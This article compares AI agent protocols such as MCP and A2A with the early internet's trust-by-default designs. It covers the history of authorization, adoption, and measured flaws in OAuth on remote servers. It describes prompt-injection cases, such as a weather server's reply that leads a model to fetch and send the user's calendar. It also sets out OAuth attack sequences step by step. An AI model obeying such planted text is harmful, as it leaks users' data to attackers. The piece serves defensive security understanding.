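# AI agent protocols and the early internet's habit of trusting by default

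## What agent protocols do, and how the early internet trusted its users

AI agent protocols are shared rules by which programs built on language models connect to outside tools and to one another. A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that takes actions in several steps by calling tools. For example, it might search a mailbox, read the results, and then change a calendar entry. Without a common protocol, each pairing of an agent and a tool may need its own connector. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, replaces those connectors with one format and is now the most widely used protocol of its kind. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to other agents. Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the Linux Foundation, which looks after open-source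 projects.

AI agent protocols resemble those of the early internet, which moved mail and data between computers for years before anyone added a reliable check on who had sent them. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) gives the fullest academic comparison of the two so far. How close the resemblance is depends on what each protocol does with a message it receives.

### One request through MCP

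MCP divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the application that runs the agent, such as a chat app or a code editor. A tool server, which MCP's documents call an MCP server, offers tools or data to agents. The client is the part of the host that connects to one tool server, and the host creates a new client for each server it connects to (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Some tool servers run on the user's machine, where the host starts them. Others run elsewhere and serve many clients over the web.

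Suppose that a user has connected a chat app to a weather server and asks whether to take an umbrella in New York. The client has already requested a list of the server's tools. Each entry in the list holds a name, a schema of the inputs that the tool accepts, and a tool description, which is text from the server's developer about what the tool does and when to use it. The host merges the lists from all its servers and gives them to the model along with the user's question. The model picks the weather tool and fills in the city. The host intercepts that choice, and the client sends the server a message which, stripped to its core, looks like this:

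```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": { "location": "New York" }
  }
}
```

The server looks up the weather and returns a line of text with the temperature and sky conditions. The host adds that line to the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it writes its next words. The model then answers the user or calls another tool.

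Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model may find and call them without a person selecting each one. It recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. In standards language, this recommendation is a SHOULD rather than a binding MUST, so a developer may set it aside for good reason.

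The full message also includes the protocol version and, normally, the client's name. The client supplies this name for debugging and compatibility, and nothing in the message proves it is accurate. The server's name in the reply is also unproven, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification advises developers against using it even to tell two servers apart. Developers who want proof of identity need a separate layer. For servers on the web, the specification recommends OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize a program to act on an account they hold elsewhere.

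MCP is designed to keep servers apart. Under the principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. But the model's context has no such partitions by default. The user's question, the tool descriptions from every server and the results of every call reach the model as text, and models learn in training to follow instructions in text. They cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from a sentence that a stranger has slipped into a search result.

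Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places text in something the model will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose the weather server's reply contains the temperature, followed by a request for a copy of the user's calendar. A model that also has a calendar tool may fetch the calendar and send it to the weather server in another call. Every message in that exchange is valid MCP, and the user may notice only a forecast.

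A2A connects one agent to another. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), the calling agent gets a published card describing the other agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but it cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or model. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* gives the example of a repair shop where a mechanic agent reads a car's fault codes through MCP and asks a supplier's agent for a part through A2A.

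### Sender addresses and source addresses

Email on the early internet worked much like paper post. A program with a message to deliver connected to a mail server, gave the sender's and recipient's addresses, and handed over the text. The server needed the recipient's address to deliver the message, but needed the sender's only for replies and failure notices. It therefore recorded whatever sender's address the program gave, which meant that anyone who could connect could send email under any name.

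The internet carries all data in packets, each with a source address and a destination address. Routers, the machines that pass packets from one network to the next, use the destination address to choose a packet's next stop. They don't need the source address for this, and early routers did not check it. A machine could therefore send a packet under another machine's address, though any reply would go to the other machine.

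Neither design was careless for its time. Bucknall and colleagues describe the network of the 1970s as small, closed and used mostly by academics, at a time when few people had a computer and access from home seemed implausible. Its users relied on personal trust and academic integrity for security. Bucknall and colleagues quote a passage arguing that scholars should not need "walls as high as the sky" to keep their work private, since such walls would also hinder the exchange of information and the scholars had the skill to climb them anyway. There was also a practical reason for trust, because mail often travelled through several intermediate machines, so the machine delivering a message was often legitimately not the sender's own.

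### The Morris worm and Bellovin's paper

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The whole network had just over 60,000 computers, according to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991). University experts cleared most sites within two days. The worm took up computing and staff time but did no permanent damage, though GAO found that a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive.

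The worm spread in several ways. A debugging option in a common mail program let it put commands where a recipient's address belonged. It also used a remote login service from the University of California, Berkeley, that admitted users from a list of trusted machines without a password, so one infected machine could give the worm access to others that trusted it. The worm also guessed passwords.

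The first route works like prompt injection, in that text arrives where a program expects data and the program carries it out as a command. Administrators could fix this by turning off the debugging option, but the problem is much harder to fix in agents because a model that stopped acting on text would be useless.

Morris was also the kind of user the network's design assumed. Spafford wrote that the internet came under attack "from within". Trust among scholars had therefore failed before the general public began using the internet.

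By then Steven Bellovin, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had nearly finished *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*, which he published in April 1989. TCP/IP is the pair of protocols that address and deliver data across the internet. The worm had relied largely on bugs and poor passwords, but Bellovin deliberately left such bugs out and described flaws "inherent in the protocols, regardless of the correctness of any implementations". His interest had begun with accidents on the company's network, which made it clear, he recalled in 2004, that "anything that could happen by accident could be done deliberately". In one, a colleague plugged a new workstation into the wrong cable, and its software gave it the router's address.

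His best-known example turns an unverified source address into a break-in. It combines Berkeley's trusted-machine lists with the way that TCP opens a connection:

1. The calling machine sends a starting number. The server answers with a starting number of its own, and the caller must acknowledge that second number before any data can flow.
2. The attacker sends the opening packet under the address of a trusted machine. The server's answer goes to the trusted machine, so the attacker never sees the number in it.
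3. On Berkeley's version of Unix, the server's number rose by a fixed amount each second and by half that amount with each new connection. The attacker makes one ordinary connection beforehand, reads the current number and calculates the next.
4. The attacker acknowledges the calculated number and sends a command. If the trusted machine is switched off or too busy to object, the server runs the command as if its trusted neighbour had sent it.

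Robert Morris, who later wrote the worm, had found this method. Bellovin showed that following the TCP standard exactly would not have stopped it. The standard called for a counter that advances about 250,000 times a second, so an attacker who can time the round trip to within 10 milliseconds has to choose among 2,500 possible numbers (250,000 × 0.01). Bellovin estimated that, at five seconds per attempt, the attacker would have a reasonable chance of success in 7,500 seconds, about two hours, and near-certainty within a day. He concluded that source addresses were "all but worthless" as proof of identity and that the internet needed cryptographic authentication. But he acknowledged that encryption devices were expensive, often slow and rare outside government, which partly explains why nobody had insisted on them.

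*A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”*, Bellovin's annotated reprint, includes the correction that no official standard had ever endorsed logging users in by source address, which was Berkeley's idea. TCP's designers had promised reliable delivery but not secrecy or proof of identity, and the fault lay in software that relied on TCP for those as well. MCP likewise delivers a tool's text intact but does not guarantee that the text is safe to obey. A host relies on that missing guarantee when it passes the text to a model that can freely choose which tools to use.

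### Three choices to compare

The comparison between the early internet and agent protocols rests on three choices. Default trust in inputs means that a program acts on a message's contents or stated origin without verifying them. Deferred authentication means that a protocol works fully before either side has proved its identity, and leaves that proof to an optional feature or a later version. Adoption before hardening means that so many independent parties have built on a protocol that an incompatible change is hard to make, while known weaknesses remain unfixed.

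A protocol can correct one of these and keep the others. Bellovin pointed out in 2004 that email authentication proves who a sender is, but a spammer who owns a domain can truthfully send from it. By the same logic, a tool server with valid credentials can still return text that hijacks an agent, either because its owner is hostile or because it passed on a web page that a stranger wrote.

MCP departs from the old pattern in part, because its documentation acknowledges the danger. The current specification requires clients to treat the optional annotations on a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. Early MCP also had something like the internet's small circle of known users, since a tool server on the user's own machine typically serves one client and has little need to check who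 is calling. But the material that such a server fetches can come from anywhere, so agents never had a closed community to rely on for that material.

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, security guidance issued in May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) writes that MCP was released with a "flexible and underspecified design", much like early web protocols. The agency adds that MCP spread faster than its security model developed, that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that one agent often accepts another's output as valid without checking it. The NSA mentions the web only in passing and does not develop the comparison.

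It also objected that MCP reverses the usual pattern, in which clients send requests and servers respond. The protocol has since partly restored that pattern. According to the release notes for the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a tool server can no longer initiate requests to the client. If it needs more input, it requests it in its reply to the client's call.

Bucknall and colleagues compare agent protocols with the early internet's protocols and conclude that a protocol which neglects security early builds up a deficit that becomes harder to repair as adoption rises. They also conclude that a small number of people and companies can now decide how agent protocols develop. They acknowledge that the analogy is weak in one respect, because the internet's protocols grew out of decades of publicly funded research, while companies built the agent protocols in months. They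 argue that the conditions for a security deficit are present in MCP, though they do not claim to have measured one, and they call for empirical studies of the servers already in use.

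## Why the protocols were adopted before they were secured

In July 2024 David Soria Parra, who built software tools for Anthropic's staff, kept copying and pasting text between the company's desktop app and his code editor because he couldn't add either program's features to the other. He took the problem to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, and they designed MCP to solve it. In Latent Space's podcast interview *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025), they described its origin as "us two guys in a room riffing", with no larger company strategy behind it.

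The Model Context Protocol connects AI apps to tools. Its designers borrowed the idea of a shared protocol from the Language Server Protocol, which lets different code editors use the same helper program for a given programming language. Without a shared protocol, connecting 10 apps to 100 tools takes up to 1,000 connectors (10 × 100). If every app and tool supports the same protocol, developers write only 110 pieces of software (10 + 100).

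### A protocol for one machine

In the first working version, the host started each tool server as a program on the user's own machine, and the two exchanged text directly. Authorization looked unimportant in this setup because, as Soria Parra explained in Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026), a program the user starts already has full access to the user's computer, so a login between it and the host would protect very little. If the server needed a password for an outside service, its developer could store it with the server. For that reason, a developer in *Authentication*, the project's public GitHub thread, called local authentication "essentially a solved problem".

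The reasoning fails once the server runs on another computer, where anyone who can reach its address can send it a request. Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024 with remote connections half finished. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported that people could try it only through Anthropic's desktop app, with servers on their own machines. The specification, he noted, already described how to reach a server over the web. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, Spahr-Summers told early readers that both of the project's software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code for building clients and servers, also supported remote connections. He added that deployment, authentication and security were "not quite a complete story yet" and that the team would work through them in the coming weeks. In the GitHub thread, the team replied that it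 had thought about authentication, but "definitely not enough to bake something into the spec yet".

The specification first included authorization rules, as an optional feature, in its version of 26 March 2025. For the four months before that, developers could put a tool server on the web, but the specification didn't cover how to check who was calling it. One participant in the GitHub thread advised anyone sharing a server with a team to put it behind a proxy, an intermediate program that checks callers.

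For *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2025), researchers at the security firm IOActive tested how easily a private server could become public. They set up an existing tool server with a database behind it, connected without credentials, and found a tool that would run database queries for them. Changing one network setting would have opened the database to outsiders. The researchers then searched the internet and found two public MCP servers, one of which a scanning service had already marked as compromised. The search showed that such exposure happened, but two servers are too few to show how common it was.

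### Why the creators waited

MCP's creators could start from OAuth, a published standard since 2012, but Soria Parra says it fitted badly. OAuth mostly requires the connection between two programs to be set up in advance. A developer registers an app with a service, receives an identifier, and builds it into the app. MCP was meant to let any client connect to any server, including servers that the client's developer had never heard of. The engineer Kenton Varda, quoted in Willison (2025), makes the same point. MCP came to rely on an OAuth extension called dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself on first contact. The extension dates from 2015, but Varda says "practically nobody actually implemented" it before MCP. In 2024 the designers therefore had a written standard for their problem but very little working software to copy, which is a fair reason for some delay.

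Their other reason was caution. A protocol's designers can't undo a mistake without breaking the software that depends on it. The pair therefore preferred to accept only what they were sure of and let developers improvise in the meantime. "Adding is easy. Removing is hard," they said in the Latent Space interview. They also worried that a formal standards body would slow the work down.

The maxim holds for optional features but not for requirements. A rule that every remote server must authenticate its callers makes existing servers that don't do so noncompliant, so adding it late breaks compatibility much as removing a feature does. By allowing remote connections first, the creators kept their freedom to design authorization well, but they missed the only chance to require it without breaking existing servers.

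### How adoption fed itself

A protocol becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Each new tool server gave app makers another reason to support MCP, and each app that supported it gave tool makers a larger audience. Early developers mostly wanted to get something working quickly. Anthropic helped by publishing 13 example servers, and one of the Latent Space hosts credited the launch's success partly to people copying and extending them. Requiring authentication would have added work for the author of every remote server, while much of the benefit would have gone to other people.

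Large companies joined within months:

- **Microsoft** built the SDK for C#, a programming language. The creators called it a week-old addition in an interview recorded while the authorization rules were still a draft, which puts it no later than March 2025.
- **OpenAI** announced its support in March 2025. The news report that Bucknall and colleagues cite is dated 26 March, the same date as the first version with authorization rules.
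- **Google** had announced support by the time the Latent Space interview came out on 3 April.

MCP had been public for six months when OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral all added it to their developer APIs in late May, on the 21st, 22nd and 27th. Willison noted the three additions with some amazement.

In another Hacker News thread, an anonymous commenter called MCP "too complex for what it is supposed to do" and preferred a plain web service described in OpenAPI, an older and widely supported format for documenting web interfaces, but planned to implement MCP anyway "because it is gathering momentum". One comment is thin evidence about a whole market, but it shows a network effect shaping one developer's decision. MCP made a first local server easy to write, and after that its head start mattered more than its design.

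### What the server count measures

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found 73,338 potential MCP servers as of February 2026, about 15 months after launch. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the internet, which took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts (connected computers), although MCP servers and hosts are different things.

Stein counted entries in public catalogues. Most were GitHub repositories that mentioned "mcp server" in their name, description, documentation or tags, and the rest came from a registry called Smithery and published lists. After he removed duplicates, unrelated code and entries without clearly defined tools, 19,388 servers remained. Each is a piece of published software, and the count doesn't measure how many machines, if any, run it.

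Lottor (1992), in *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*, searched the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names and addresses, to count hosts, or machines. He found 56,000 in October 1988 and 80,000 in January 1989. He included machines that outsiders could not reach, and regarded his totals as minimums.

The comparison also depends on the starting date. The two decades are counted from 1969, when the internet's predecessor, ARPANET, began operating. ARPANET switched fully to TCP/IP only on 1 January 1983, and the internet passed 73,000 hosts about six years later. Measured from the switch, MCP was about five times as fast, not 15. Stein's stricter count narrows the gap further, since the internet passed 19,388 hosts between November 1986 and December 1987, about four to five years after the switch.

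MCP grew faster by any of these measures, but publishing a tool server is much easier than connecting a computer was in 1988. AI coding agents made it easier still. Stein found signs of their use in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. The count of 19,388 verified servers is a better guide than the headline figure to how many independent developers would have to update their code if the protocol changed. Downloads are more concentrated. Companies' official servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads Stein recorded, although they provide under 5% of the tools.

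The stakes also rose, as tools that change something, such as those that edit files or send emails, grew from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated usage from downloads, which show that someone installed a server, but not that an agent called it.

### Who is left responsible

According to MCP's documentation, which the NSA quoted in its guidance, "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." Enforcement therefore falls to the developers who build hosts and servers, and to users. Under the specification, "users must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations." That is a lot to ask of someone who has connected a calendar and a weather service and wants to know whether it will rain. The NSA also found that some implementations give users no way to record such approvals.

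The documentation is right that the protocol cannot enforce consent, because no message format can establish that a person understood a consent box. Soria Parra compares MCP with HTTP, the web's protocol, which does not distinguish PayPal's site from a fraudulent one. He doubts that a central authority could settle the matter, because a website's certificate has the same limit that Bellovin saw in email authentication. But leaving authentication optional was a choice, since a specification can require every remote server to refuse callers without a valid access token, and a simple test can check whether a server complies. IOActive asked for mandatory authentication in June 2025, arguing that developers could otherwise leave it out and still claim full compliance.

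### Would a heavier protocol have failed?

The internet's history offers a good argument for launching a protocol before its specification is complete. In the 1980s the main rival to TCP/IP was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a suite of protocols from the international standards bodies. As Bucknall and colleagues recount, it had the backing of the European Community, national telephone administrations and large manufacturers such as IBM. Its committees tried to write complete specifications before anyone had built working versions, and because they had to satisfy so many competing interests, the specifications were hard to implement compatibly. The engineers behind TCP/IP insisted on working implementations and improved their protocols through use. By the early 1990s many OSI committees were organizing their own work over TCP/IP email. A version of MCP that tried to settle every security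 question in advance might likewise have lost to a cruder protocol.

But OSI failed because it tried to specify everything at once, and nobody was proposing that for MCP. A single rule that remote servers must authenticate their callers would not have burdened developers who ran servers on their own machines, which was all that Anthropic's app supported at launch. Authorization also didn't put people off once it arrived. The Latent Space hosts listed the March 2025 update among the reasons MCP had won, and by November 2025 Varda considered clarity about authorization MCP's "big advantage" over OpenAPI. This evidence is only suggestive, because the rules were optional and developers who disliked them could ignore them. The internet also turned out to need one part of OSI, the X.509 format for the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity today.

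A compulsory rule in November 2024 would have been risky because it would have relied on an OAuth extension that almost nobody had built, and the project replaced its preferred registration method a year after launch. It would have been safer to leave remote connections out of the SDKs until the rules were ready. That would have meant about four months without official support for remote servers, when programmers on Hacker News were already complaining that MCP worked only locally.

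### What the two groups of designers knew

The internet's designers in the 1970s had a small, closed network and no earlier internet to learn from, while MCP's designers had the internet's record and more recent failures. In *MCP security isn’t inevitable*, Jason Stanley points to Universal Plug and Play (UPnP), a family of protocols that lets devices on a home or office network find and control one another without any setup. UPnP relied on the local network being safe. Some devices ended up exposed beyond it, manufacturers patched them unevenly, and many security-conscious operators switched it off, while most people left it on. UPnP is a closer precedent for MCP than ARPANET is, because the designers of both UPnP and MCP treated a local setting as a security boundary, and people then used the software outside it. Stanley does not think MCP must end the same way, and he credits its community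 with serious work on authorization and guidance for developers.

Prompt injection was also known by 2024. Security researchers had written about it publicly since 2022, and one early commenter on Hacker News refused to give a model access to a database without a way to approve its changes. Soria Parra acknowledged in 2026 that MCP "amplifies" the problem by connecting models to outside sources, but his remarks do not show how much weight he and Spahr-Summers gave it before launch.

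The protocols' designers knew about prompt injection, but nobody had a reliable cure for it. Authentication was easier because a standard already existed and needed adapting. The designers could still limit the damage from prompt injection, and some of that work came later. By 2026, working groups were discussing stricter rules for sensitive data. Under these rules, for example, a client handling health records could connect only to the server that supplied them.

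## How a tool server checks who is calling

The first MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Base Protocol* (2024), had no authorization rules and let each client and server agree on their own method. The maintainers have revised the rules four times since.

| Version | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No rules |
| 26 March 2025 | Optional rules based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth |
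| 18 June 2025 | Access tokens tied to a single tool server |
| 25 November 2025 | A new way for unknown clients to identify themselves, preferred to dynamic client registration |
| 28 July 2026 | Dynamic client registration deprecated, a check on which login server answered, sessions removed |

### Authorization is still optional

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes authorization as "OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", the same wording as in March 2025. A remote server that supports authorization SHOULD follow the OAuth rules, but its developer may use something else, such as a fixed key for each customer. A server on the user's own machine should skip OAuth and take any passwords it needs from its local settings. These rules are less strict than those described by three researchers at the internet security company Akamai in June 2026, a month before the final text.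 They wrote that the update "forces a move to strict OAuth 2.1 requirements" (Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*).

The strict rules apply once a developer chooses OAuth. According to the Akamai post, the 2026 version made one of them mandatory, a protection called PKCE, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the March 2025 text, already required it of all clients. The NSA's May 2026 guidance predates the July version, but its complaint that many implementations omit authentication still holds because the July version allows them to.

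Authorization could be compulsory except for servers that declare themselves public. The exemption would address the reasonable case for leaving authorization optional, which is that a server that reports the weather doesn't need to identify its callers, and a login would only put people off. July 2026 would have been a good time to add this rule, since the removal of sessions was already forcing developers to update their code.

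### One login, step by step

In OAuth, the tool server holds the data, and an authorization server, or login server, checks who the user is and issues access tokens. One program may do both jobs, as in the March 2025 specification's main example. Since June 2025 the specification has treated them as separate roles, which makes it easier for a company to use a login server it already has.

Suppose that a chat app wants to read a user's calendar from a remote tool server. Under the 2026 rules, the login goes as follows:

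1. The client sends a request without a token. The tool server refuses it and replies with the address of a document about itself.
2. The client reads the document, which names the login server. It then fetches the login server's own description, which includes a unique identifier called the issuer.
3. The client obtains or supplies an ID that the login server will accept.
4. The client generates a long random string, the verifier, and calculates a hash of it, the challenge. Anyone can calculate the challenge from the verifier, but nobody can feasibly work backwards. The client records the issuer and opens the user's browser at the login server, passing along the challenge and the tool server's address.
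5. The user logs in and approves the request. The login server sends the browser back to the client's return address with a temporary code and, ideally, its issuer identifier.
6. The client checks the issuer identifier, then sends the code and the verifier directly to the login server.
7. The login server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from step 4. If they match, it issues an access token.
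8. The client attaches the token to every request, and the tool server checks that the token is valid and meant for that server.

The verifier and challenge make up PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The code in step 5 passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. A program on a company's server could protect the code with a password, but an app on people's laptops can't keep a password secret, because anyone with a copy of the app can extract it. With PKCE, the client uses a new secret for each login, so a thief who has only the code can't exchange it for a token. Since November 2025, clients have had to abandon the login if the login server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

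The token also carries scopes, which are permissions such as reading files but not changing them. The November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification recommends requesting only the scopes a task needs, and the tool server can list them when it refuses the first request. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope in the server's public description because, according to the specification, a general-purpose client usually knows too little about a service to choose. If a developer lists too many scopes, users can therefore face a broad request, with only the consent page to limit it.

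Anyone who holds an access token can use it. A valid token shows that a user approved a client, but not that the user wanted a particular call. If an attacker takes over the agent through prompt injection, the client will attach the same valid token to the attacker's request.

### How an unknown client introduces itself

Step 3 is difficult when the login server has never seen the client before. The March 2025 version recommended dynamic client registration, in which the client sends its name and return addresses and receives an ID. This takes no human effort, but a stranger can register under any name with any return address unless the login server adds its own checks.

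An attacker can exploit this by registering a client with a familiar name and a return address on the attacker's own website. The attacker then sends the victim a link to the real login page. If the victim approves, the login server sends the code to the attacker. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the login and already has the verifier.

The November 2025 version therefore preferred client metadata documents. The client's ID is now a web address, and the login server fetches a short document from it. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the login server to check that the ID in the document matches that web address exactly and that the document lists the return address in the request. An attacker can still copy an app's name, but can't publish a document on the developer's website without breaking into it. A login server can also accept only trusted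 domains as an extra precaution.

Under the new method, a malicious program could still use a genuine desktop app's ID and receive the code, because desktop apps usually receive it at an address on the user's own machine. Login servers must therefore show the host name of the return address on the consent page, and the specification recommends an extra warning for addresses on the user's machine. The method also creates a new risk because login servers now fetch addresses that strangers supply, and an attacker could supply the address of a private machine that only the login server can reach.

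The July 2026 version deprecated dynamic registration. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) sets a minimum of twelve months between deprecation and removal, so dynamic registration will remain in the specification until at least July 2027. In the meantime, clients may fall back on it when a login server doesn't support metadata documents. An attacker can keep using any open registration service until its operator shuts it down, whatever method honest clients use.

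### A token meant for another service

Suppose that a company uses one login server for its calendar and payroll tools, and that the login server's tokens identify the employee but don't specify where they are valid. An attacker sets up a weather server and lists the company's login server in its public description. An employee connects the weather server to a chat app, sees the company's real login page, and approves. The chat app sends the resulting token to the weather server, as the protocol requires, and the attacker presents it to the payroll server. The payroll server accepts the token because the company's login server issued it, and returns the employee's pay records.

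The June 2025 version addressed this by giving each token an audience, the server it is meant for. The client must send the tool server's address both when it opens the login page and when it exchanges the code for a token. The login server records that address in the token, and the payroll server must reject a token issued for the weather server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the protection depends on the login server supporting this feature, but clients must send the address even if it doesn't.

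The same version banned token passthrough, in which a tool server forwards the client's token to another service. That service might treat the token as already checked by the tool server, or treat the tool server itself as entitled to the data. This can produce a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its legitimate powers. A tool server that calls another service must now obtain a separate token for that service.

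### A code from another login server

In a mix-up attack, the client mistakes one login server for another. This can happen when a chat app already uses a legitimate login server for the user's email, and the user then connects a tool server whose login server belongs to an attacker.

1. The client records the attacker's login server as the issuer and opens the user's browser there.
2. The attacker's server redirects the browser to the email service's login server, with a request that appears to come from the chat app. It copies the client's PKCE challenge into that request.
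3. The user sees the genuine email login page and approves. The email login server sends a code to the chat app's usual return address.
4. The client still has the attacker's server on record, so it sends the code and the verifier there.
5. The attacker exchanges both at the email login server for a token to read the user's mail.

PKCE fails here because the client gives the verifier to the attacker. The 2026 version fixes this by having the email login server add its issuer identifier to the message in step 3. The client must compare that identifier with the one it recorded in step 1, and it discards the code if they differ.

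McCaffrey (2026), an MCP core maintainer, describes this check as mandatory in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* and says it closes an entire class of attacks. The final text is looser. Clients must check an identifier if they receive one, but login servers only SHOULD send it, which means they can leave it out. If the email login server does so, the client rejects the response only if the login server it has on record declared that it would send one. In this attack, the server on record belongs to the attacker, who can omit that declaration so that the client continues. The maintainers expect a future version to require login servers to send the identifier.

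Mix-up attacks are more of a problem for MCP than for most websites. A website's developer typically chooses a few login providers in advance, but an MCP client uses whichever login server a newly connected tool server specifies. When the maintainers announced the draft, they said the check was needed because one client connects to many servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Both fixes were already in OAuth standards, the one for naming a token's audience since 2020 and the one for the issuer check since 2022. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, writes that none of that version's six authorization changes introduced a fundamentally new concept. Unlike the encryption that Bellovin called for on the early internet, these fixes need no special equipment. They only add a few fields and checks to messages that OAuth software already handles.

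### What servers on the web actually do

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far real servers follow these rules. They used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to find 28,715 candidate addresses, then sent MCP's opening message to each. They counted 7,973 live servers. Two researchers reviewed 100 of these by hand and found only one that wasn't a real MCP server.

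| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers in the first row, but they don't give its size. Most were tests or demonstrations that did not appear to hold sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, which its operators had put online without authentication by mistake. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The 40.55% is therefore a good measure of how often operators skip authentication, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much private data is exposed.

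The search also missed servers behind firewalls and some delivery networks. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reports that a scan by the security firm Censys in late April 2026 found 12,520 exposed MCP services.

The second part of the study tested 119 of the OAuth servers for flaws. The researchers chose them in two stages:

- **Registration:** They kept only the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic client registration, because registering by hand with each of the others would have taken too long.
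- **Testability:** They removed 387 duplicates and 32 servers that turned out to need no authentication. Another 573 were untestable, including 316 with strict company access controls and 207 that failed to connect or run. Seven more completed the login without any action by the user.

All 119 had at least one flaw, and 115 (96.6%) had one in client registration. The researchers checked every flaw by hand after their software flagged it.

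| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---:|
| Registration accepts any return address | 114 |
| Login works without PKCE or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| Consent page does not show the return address | 72 |
| Login server accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| Login server accepts a client ID that it never issued | 12 |
| PKCE is missing when the tool server logs in to another service | 12 |
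| An attacker can alter the return address during that second login | 7 |
| A code works more than once | 6 |
| The value that protects against forged logins is missing or predictable | 3 |

The paper reports 325 flaws in total, although its counts for the nine types add up to 335. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding.

The 96.6% figure applies only to the 119 servers, about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study. The researchers selected them because they offered dynamic registration, so all of them were exposed to its risks. The sample also excluded servers with strict company access controls, which may well be more secure. The most common flaw is almost built into open registration, because a web app that the login server has never encountered needs to register a return address on its own site, and an attacker's site can look just as legitimate. Developers who followed the March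 2025 recommendation to support dynamic registration without adding restrictions would have ended up with this flaw.

OAuth has a poor record outside MCP too. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attackers could bypass or weaken PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tests, but it suggests that MCP's developers inherited many of these problems from OAuth.

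The flaws can still do serious harm. One server gave AI coding tools access to an app's error reports and let anyone register a return address, so an attacker who persuaded a user to approve one link could take over the user's session. Another server, which let users create and edit documents, accepted altered return addresses and did not require PKCE. The researchers did not take over any real user's account, and they reported the flaws to the companies involved. Nine of the flaws were listed in the public CVE catalogue, seven of them for open registration.

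Zhou and colleagues recommend that login servers restrict return addresses, move to client metadata documents and refuse any login without PKCE. MCP already requires clients to use PKCE, but the login server has to enforce this because an attacker can write a client that doesn't comply.

### What developers took on when sessions ended

Until July 2026, a client and a remote server began with a handshake, and the server could then assign a session ID for the client to repeat in each later request. This was awkward for large services, because either every request had to reach the machine that issued the ID or all their machines had to share session records. The 2026 version removed the handshake and the session, so any machine can now answer any request.

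Zavodchik and colleagues welcome the fact that the new version stops attackers from using a stolen session ID to pose as the user, which was sometimes possible before. But sessions were never meant to replace authentication. The March 2025 rules already required a client using OAuth to send its access token with every request, even within a session, so servers that followed those rules lost no identity check when the new version removed sessions.

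They did lose a standard place to keep track of a task. A shopping server that needs to remember a basket can now issue a handle, such as a basket number, which the model includes in later calls. The maintainers prefer this to a hidden session because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another. Kale objects that prompt injection can also reach anything the model sees. A malicious support ticket could get an agent to reveal a handle or use one the attacker has planted, and Kale calls such a handle "a valid credential". That is true only if the server accepts the handle as proof of identity. If the server also checks the access token and confirms that the basket belongs to that user, a stolen handle is of little use to anyone else.

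A similar problem arises when a tool pauses to ask the user a question. Suppose a server is about to delete three files and needs confirmation. It can send its progress to the client in a block of data, which the client returns with the user's answer. A dishonest client could change the list of files before sending it back. Zavodchik and colleagues criticized the draft for warning developers about tampering without specifying how to prevent it. According to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, the final text tells servers to treat the returned data as if an attacker controlled it, and requires protection against tampering. A server can detect tampering by attaching a cryptographic code that only it can produce. An unaltered block may still belong to another user, so the server also has to check ownership.

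The Akamai researchers, whose company sells protection for this kind of traffic, raise several other concerns:

- **Unsigned metadata:** A client can attach extra information to its messages, including a false claim to be an administrator. A server that believes the claim may give it access to other customers' data.
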